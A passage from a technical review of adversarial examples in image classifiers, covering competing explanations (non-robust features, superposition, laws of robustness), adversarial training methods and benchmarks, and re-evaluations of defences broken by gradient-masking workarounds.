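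*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration of measure on real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which reviews these theorems, likewise treats them as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible.

### Thin sheets of data

Photographs may lie near a thin, curved sheet inside the cube instead of being spread through all of it. If so, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, an attacker can leave the sheet in many directions. A sheet of paper in a room has only one direction at right angles to it, but a 100-dimensional sheet in a 3,072-dimensional space has 2,972. The training images show where the classes differ on the sheet but give little information about the space around it.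 A decision boundary may therefore separate the training images correctly and still pass very close to them.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin proposed a similar account, in which the boundary tilts towards the data because the network overfits, learning accidental details of its training images. If so, better regularisation, which discourages overfitting, might solve the problem.

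The sphere experiment is evidence that this explanation is incomplete, since the attack there never left the surface on which the data lie. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial perturbations carried information useful for classifying new images, which is further evidence against the overfitting version.

### Too little data or too few parameters

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show that a dataset can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. In their model, each class is a cloud of points with normally distributed noise:

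$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad y\in\{-1,+1\}$$

The two classes are centred at θ* and −θ*, and the noise σ is the same in each of the d coordinates of x. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarises the result that, when the noise is low enough for a single labelled example to produce an accurate classifier, robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations can require on the order of √d examples.

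As an invented example, let d be 3,072, let each value of θ* be +1 or −1, and let σ be 4. The simplest classifier uses one labelled example as its list of weights. On new images, its score favours the correct class by about 3,072 on average, with a random spread of about 900, so it is right more than 99% of the time. But the weights contain the noise from that one example. An attacker who can change each value of an image by 0.5 can use the signs of the weights to choose the direction of each change. This lowers the correct class's margin by about 5,050 and makes nearly every answer wrong. Averaging ten examples instead removes much of the noise from the weights. The same attack then lowers the margin by only about 2,010, and more than 99% of the answers are still right.

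The model predicts that more data should improve robustness even after clean accuracy has stopped rising. It does not predict how many photographs a network needs, because real classes do not follow the distribution it assumes. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a lack of data does not explain why a network can learn a class from adversarial examples of that class.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate robustness to model size. They measure a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a low constant cannot change its answer abruptly. Classical theory suggests that a model can fit n training examples exactly with about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input values. For the 50,000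 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

The law assumes that the training labels contain some noise and that the model fits it. The model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, which must not be extremely large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property behind the sphere result, or be a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs, so any given smooth function is very unlikely to match the noisy labels. A family of models needs many parameters before it is likely to include one that does.

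Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the condition on the inputs but obtained a weaker result. For any bounded data, the Lipschitz constant of a network with p parameters must be at least of order √(n/p), which lacks the factor d. They also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so this bound matters only for unimaginably large datasets. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

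The law gives a necessary condition. A large network can fit its data smoothly, but the law does not guarantee that training will find such a solution, and ordinary networks with many millions of parameters still fail under attack.

### Features that people do not see

The accounts so far treat adversarial examples as a defect or a side effect. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many of them come from patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attack:

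$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the class of ordinary images but fails under small adversarial perturbations. Suppose feature A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The sign of A gives the right class for 84% of images, and the sign of B does so for more than 99.9%. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours B. An attacker who can shift either feature by 0.2 reduces A's accuracy only to 79% but makes B wrong for almost every image. Training for robustness means giving up features like B, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

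To test whether real images contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a new class t. They changed the image, using 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinarily trained network tended to classify it as t, and then labelled it as t. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

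In one version, the team chose t at random, so what a person sees in the picture gives almost no information about its label. In the other, t was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible shapes in this second version would call real cats "deer" and score close to zero. The team repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

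| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that was also useful on unperturbed photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, training on them would not have helped on the test set.

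A second experiment removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image x, the team took an unrelated image and changed it until its activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network nearly matched those of x. They gave the result the label of x. The new images thus kept the features that the robust network used, while any other features were unrelated to the label. The team then trained a network on these images without adversarial training. As a control, they built a similar set using an ordinary network. The table shows results on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

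| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second kind of attack lowered accuracy by no more than two points, so a weak attack probably does not explain the robustness. The data affect how vulnerable a network becomes, even when the training method stays the same. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, so the filtered images did not preserve all of that network's robustness.

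The feature account also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data should pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set in which each class was relabeled as the next one. The designs that scored higher on the real test set were also fooled more often by perturbations from the first network.

### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments and the original team's replies. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and obtained the same effect. None of the commentators reported a failed replication, and most of the disagreement was about what the results mean.

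Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, identified a problem with the random labels. A perturbation towards "dog" may add faint traces of features that people can see, and a network could learn from those. He calculated that this explains at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. He found no such effect in the version that relabelled each class as the next one, where visible features point to the wrong answer. That version is therefore stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

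In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that the formal definition is too broad, because a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one also counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but argued that such mixtures cannot explain the experiment, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

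Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. He also made a dataset without non-robust features, but networks trained on it still became vulnerable when they overfitted or when some labels were wrong. Both results show that adversarial examples can also be defects of a single network. The original team agreed and said it had never meant to rule this out, only to claim that fixing such defects would not be enough.

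Eric Wallace trained networks on images with other kinds of wrong labels, such as a model's mistakes or its predictions for an unrelated dataset, and these networks also did well on real test images. The relabelled images may therefore simply pass on what the first network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues reply that what it had learned could help only if it consisted of features that are useful on real images, and that the effect also appears when the second network has a different design.

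Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer considered non-robust features a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns and fail when the data change. They wanted robustness research to cover more than small perturbations. The sixth comment, by Reiichiro Nakano, applied robust networks to artistic image editing and does little to explain why small perturbations work.

Later papers tried to describe non-robust features more precisely. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, rather than to meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.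 *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights.

### Features that share dimensions

Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature becomes active, the network's readings of others change too.

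Three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart. If the second feature has a strength of 1, it changes the reading of the first by cos 120°, or −0.5. In a large network, each interference may be much smaller, but an attacker can exploit many at once. Suppose 1,000 features each interfere with the feature for "cat" by 0.05 per unit of strength, and the attacker shifts the strength of each by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the "cat" reading. The reading then falls by 5. These small effects add up as they do in the linear account, but over features instead of pixels.

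Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. That result fits their hypothesis, but adversarial training could also have made the network robust in some other way and reduced superposition as a by-product.

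*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the input data influence which features a network places in neighbouring directions, and that this arrangement determines which perturbations work. Networks trained on similar data should arrange their features similarly, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. The paper tests these predictions in small networks with a controllable number of dimensions. It concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network without it may still be vulnerable for other reasons.

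*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers an explanation for Gorton and Lewis's finding. Adversarial training removes non-robust features from a network, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. On average, the removed features had interfered with others more than the remaining ones did. The remaining features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which keeps their interference with the rest low. If this is right, the loss of non-robust features causes the drop in superposition.

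### Which accounts can hold together

The accounts suggest different remedies, and each has a different weak point.

| Account | Remedy it suggests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear behaviour | Less linear models | Less linear classifiers are not more robust |
| Concentration of measure | Far fewer ordinary errors | Real images are not spread evenly |
| Overfitting and tilted boundaries | Better regularisation | Perturbations carry useful information |
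| Sample complexity | More training data | Assumes very simple classes |
| Law of robustness | More parameters | Necessary but not sufficient |
| Non-robust features | Training that discourages them | Some adversarial examples contain none |
| Superposition | Less sharing of dimensions | Most direct evidence comes from toy models |

Most of these explanations can be true at once because they answer different questions. Non-robust features are a property of the data, while superposition is a way for a network to store what it has learned. The linear account explains how small changes to many pixels or features can add up to a large change in the output. Ilyas and colleagues also think their account explains why robust training needs more data, since it discards part of the information in each image. Under the law of robustness, a small model may be unable to fit the data smoothly even when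 there is enough of it.

The stronger versions of some accounts conflict with the evidence. Overfitting cannot be the whole cause if networks can learn real classes from perturbations alone. Geometry also cannot make every classifier as fragile as an ordinary one, because adversarial training on the same images raised robust accuracy from 0% to 70.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The concentration theorems may still imply a maximum robust accuracy above the scores researchers have reached, but nobody knows the distribution of natural images well enough to calculate it.

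Researchers can partly settle whether a given set of perturbations are "bugs" or "features" by relabelling the perturbed images and training a new network on them. If the network does well on unmodified photographs, the perturbations contained useful features. Networks trained this way did well with perturbations from the standard attack but not with Nakkiran's, so a defence may have to deal with both bugs and features.

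## Training experiments: adversarial training and its costs

In adversarial training, researchers generate new adversarial examples from the training images at every step and train the network to classify them correctly. The method works without an explanation of why small perturbations fool the network.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (theta) that give the lowest average loss over n training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

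$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training adjusts the model's weights to minimize it. When the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the classifier must predict it. If the highest loss within the budget is below ln 2, no permitted perturbation can make the classifier mislabel that image.

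Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of ordinary size, so training approximates it with PGD. The update then treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds, because common layers aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

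### One training step

In the earlier example, feature A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, feature B averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2. Suppose a classifier computes the score A + 10B and uses the logistic function to turn it into a probability of "cat".

For an average cat, the attacker lowers both features because both have positive weights. With a learning rate of 1, training then changes each weight by the feature's value times the probability the model assigns to the wrong class.

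| Version of the cat | A | B | Probability of "cat" | Change in A's weight | Change in B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 0.1 | 0.88 | +0.12 | +0.012 |
| Attacked | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.45 | +0.44 | −0.055 |

Ordinary training would increase both weights. Adversarial training lowers the weight of B, which the attacker can reverse, and relies more on A.

For a real network, each step uses a batch of images, often 128. Ordinary training runs the batch forwards through the network once and then backwards once to compute the gradient. Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten steps and the update take eleven passes instead of one. (The attack's passes are somewhat cheaper, since they need no gradients for the weights.)

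Adversarial training with PGD lowers the loss only at the perturbations that PGD finds. A network can lower that loss without becoming robust if harmful perturbations become harder for PGD to find. The training also covers only one norm and one perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's budget was slightly larger.

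### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps per update, and it scored 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training.

Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained on PGD-attacked digits gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. As the networks got larger, the loss on attacked images fell. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the boundary between classes, which has to avoid a whole box around each image instead of a single point.

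### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but an attack can push across the decision boundary. Mądry's network had a natural error of 12.7% and a total error under attack of 54.2%, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

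Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one image is in essence

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities p for the attacked image x′ differ from those for x. A few steps of PGD find an x′ that makes this difference large. The constant β (beta) sets the weight of this second term.

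If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it, with "dog" as the only other class, the first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. The total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6, where nearly all of it comes from the second term. A higher β therefore gives more weight to stable answers relative to correct ones. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found the same pattern with another training method, where raising the trade-off parameter lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy on two networks.

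Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that training a small network, ResNet-18, with TRADES instead of PGD training raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.9% to 79.7%. The more lasting advantage of TRADES may be that the second term of its loss does not use the label y, so that term also works on unlabelled images.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

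Adversarial training can use the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, instead of PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with large perturbation budgets had no robustness to PGD. The single step produces such a limited range of perturbations that the network can learn to handle only those.

The failure is often sudden. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) defines catastrophic overfitting as a collapse of robust accuracy to almost zero during training while clean accuracy stays high. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows this happening in the ninth epoch, or pass through the training data, of a run with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

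Lin links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which the attack generates to mislead the network but which fail to do so. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which makes the next single-step attack produce more of them. The network ends up with what Lin calls a pseudo-robust shortcut, which defeats the training attack without making the network truly robust. Preventing these examples from forming also prevented the collapse.

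Other remedies start the attack from a random point, add more noise, or penalise the network when its gradient changes direction between neighbouring points. Pan and Yao tested more than twenty fast methods and PGD baselines, all on ResNet-18 with the same training schedule and no extra data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy (± standard deviation) | Training time |
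|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| Single step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| ELLE (penalises a curved loss) | 77.8% | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 min |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

The best single-step methods nearly matched the best PGD result in less than half the time. Pan helped to develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. The figures for ELLE are consistent with two normal runs and one with almost no robustness. A ten-step PGD attack largely failed to reveal the weak run, giving an average of 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. NuAT, another single-step method, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9%.

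### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then declines, although it keeps improving on the training images. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. Stopping PGD training at the peak matched nearly all the gains that researchers had claimed by then for newer training algorithms. Some of those algorithms may therefore have looked better only because their baselines had trained for too long.

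Researchers now usually keep the version of the network that does best on attacked validation images. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from many training steps, helps further. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which selected the best version of every network, the PGD baseline scored six points higher with weight averaging than without it.

Lin attributes ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to the same tendency of networks to memorise particular training patterns too strongly. The standard remedy for memorisation is more training data.

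### Unlabelled and generated images

Theory also suggested that more data would help. In the Gaussian model that Schmidt and colleagues used, training a robust classifier can require many more examples than training an accurate one. Wang, Ye and colleagues build on that model and prove that unlabelled examples, again on the order of √d of them for inputs with d values, can close the gap.

Carmon and colleagues put this into practice in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar images from the internet, and then trained a robust network on both sets. An ordinary classifier is easy to fool, but nobody attacks the images it labels here, so it is accurate enough to provide useful labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives the formula for the TRADES version,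 which adds the divergence term for both sets and a weight that balances them.

Suitable unlabelled images are not always available. Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced them with images from generators trained only on the original training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and trained their largest networks on up to 50 million generated images. A generator trained on 50,000 photographs gets all its information about the classes from those photographs, but it can give the classifier new variations instead of the same photographs repeatedly, which makes memorisation harder.

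Pan and Yao warn that very large synthetic sets may make training data harder to distinguish from test data and inflate robustness scores. This would be a serious problem if generators produced near-copies of test images. General similarity is harder to object to, because extra training data are meant to resemble the images the network will be used on.

### Separating data, architecture and algorithm

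The leading models on RobustBench differ in all three respects, so their scores alone do not show which one mattered most. Comparisons on small networks show how much can be achieved with better algorithms and no extra data. Wang, Ye and colleagues collected results for PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18.

| Method (year) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging (2018) | 83.5% | 49.9% |
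| AWP (2020) | 81.1% | 50.1% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.3% | 50.8% |
| RAAT# (2026), their own method | 82.8% | 51.7% |

The total gain is 1.8 points, less than the gain from using a larger network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PGD training reached 44.3% on ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) and 48.2% on WideResNet-34-10 (46 million).

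*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a robust accuracy of 75.3% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16. Its depth of 94 and width of 16 imply about eight times as many parameters as WideResNet-34-10, for which Gonçalves and colleagues' best result was 51.6%. If every fourfold increase in size added about four points, a network would have to be thousands of times larger than WideResNet-34-10 to close that gap. This crude extrapolation suggests that size and algorithms explain only part of the difference. Extra data, along with the longer training that makes use of it, is the most likely source of much of the rest.

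On ImageNet, by contrast, 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data, according to Bunzel, yet their average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. ImageNet already has over a million images, and newer architectures seem to have contributed more than additional data. The most robust model is based on Swin-L, a transformer, and classifies 62.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255. But the model with the highest clean accuracy is a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that starts with a short stack of convolutional layers.

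Nobody has yet shown that the new training methods of 2025 and 2026 described here help at the scale of the leading models. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested models only up to WideResNet-28-10, and Gonçalves and colleagues only up to WideResNet-34-10. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on RobustBench.

Some of these gains also depend on which attack is used to test the network. Gonçalves and colleagues inserted a module that weakens selected signals inside the network, and ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 9.5 points under a 20-step PGD attack but by 3.0 under AutoAttack. When they switched the module off after training, accuracy fell by 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack. The module therefore seems mainly to make PGD less effective at test time, while most of the AutoAttack gain comes from the changed training.

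### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), constructed a problem in which it is. One strong feature has the same sign as the correct class, +1 or −1, with probability p. Many weak features each average only +η or −η (eta), but together they identify the class almost perfectly. The attacker can change each feature by 2η. They proved that

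$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

If the strong feature has the correct sign with probability p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. An attacker can reverse the weak features of an example from class +1, making it look like one of the rare unmodified examples of class −1 whose strong feature has the wrong sign. To reach 99% clean accuracy, the classifier must get most of those rare examples right by relying on the weak features, which makes it misclassify most of the altered examples. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

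The proof requires attacked examples of one class to look like unmodified examples of the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) measured distances between images in standard datasets and found that different classes are typically further apart than twice the usual perturbation limit. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images should therefore exist, although training may not find it. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from current methods and limited data rather than a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

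An experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable. They identified training images that an attack could push across the decision boundary with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these images hardly changed the network's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. A training method based on this finding improved ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points over PGD training, though both gains are small compared with the loss.

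### Measuring the gap

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. One comparison used the best ordinary model on record, which may have a different design. A fairer one used an ordinary model with the same architecture, but only 90 of the 186 had an exact match with published scores.

| Test | Robust models | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same architecture (exact matches) | Most robust model, clean / robust |
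|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41) | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9) | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10) | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30) | 78.8% / 62.1% |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the ordinary model also benefits from a newer design and outside data. On ImageNet, Bunzel's best reference accuracy is 91.0% whether or not models trained on extra data are excluded. The model with that score, CoCa, was trained on a vast collection of captioned images outside ImageNet, so the filter meant to exclude such models evidently did not work.

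The comparison by architecture can instead understate the accuracy cost of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test had extra training data, and ordinary networks might also have improved with the same data. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older recipe, although better versions exist. The paper also contains errors. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. RobustBench is a safer source for individual models' scores.

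The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those from 2024, while the best clean accuracy of an ordinary model stayed at 99.5%. The gap narrowed as researchers adopted larger networks and trained on generated data, but we can't tell from these averages how much each change contributed.

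## Re-evaluations: defences that failed under stronger attack

Testing a defence with attacks gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and for most defences other than adversarial training that bound turned out to be far too high. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The original tests had missed adversarial examples that already existed.

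### Gradient masking and how to get around it

The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads the attacker to adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this:

- Shattered gradients occur when part of the defence has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest quarter, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
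- Stochastic gradients occur when the defence alters the image or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence passes the image through a network many times. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains.

An attack can also fail because it stops too early. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to converge. They argue that a defence does not add robustness if it only slows each attack from one second to ten.

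For shattered gradients, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the step that cleans the image and f the classifier that follows. If g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient at an image x̂:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Suppose the rounding defence turns a pixel value of 0.60 into 0.50. The true gradient is zero, so the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at 0.50 instead. If that gradient is positive, the attacker raises the original pixel to 0.63, which is within a budget of 8/255. The defence now rounds the pixel to 0.75, so the classifier's input changes by 0.25.

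When g changes the image more, the attacker can replace it with any differentiable function that behaves similarly. The attacker uses the replacement only to calculate gradients and still passes the image through the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues also used the replacement in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

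$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Attackers can defeat a randomised defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, by averaging over the defence's randomness instead of over camera angles. If a defence causes vanishing gradients, the attacker can sometimes search only among images that the defence leaves unchanged, so there is no need to compute a gradient through it.

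### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
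- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these five signs as free of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the signs do not cover every case, and are particularly concerned about defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had also cautioned that their list might be incomplete.

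### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early example of gradient masking. It trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, the temperature, then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature. The second network is then used at a temperature of 1, which leaves its logits much larger than usual.

At a temperature of 100, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck would become 400, 200 and 100. The probability of "dog" would then be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a cat picture also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

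According to Carlini and Wagner, defensive distillation had lowered the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks, which use the logits instead of the probabilities, succeeded on every image. The distilled networks were not significantly more robust than ordinary ones.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that the original papers had set. The table shows the cases for which they report both the original robust accuracy and their own result.

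| Defence | Dataset | Original test | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

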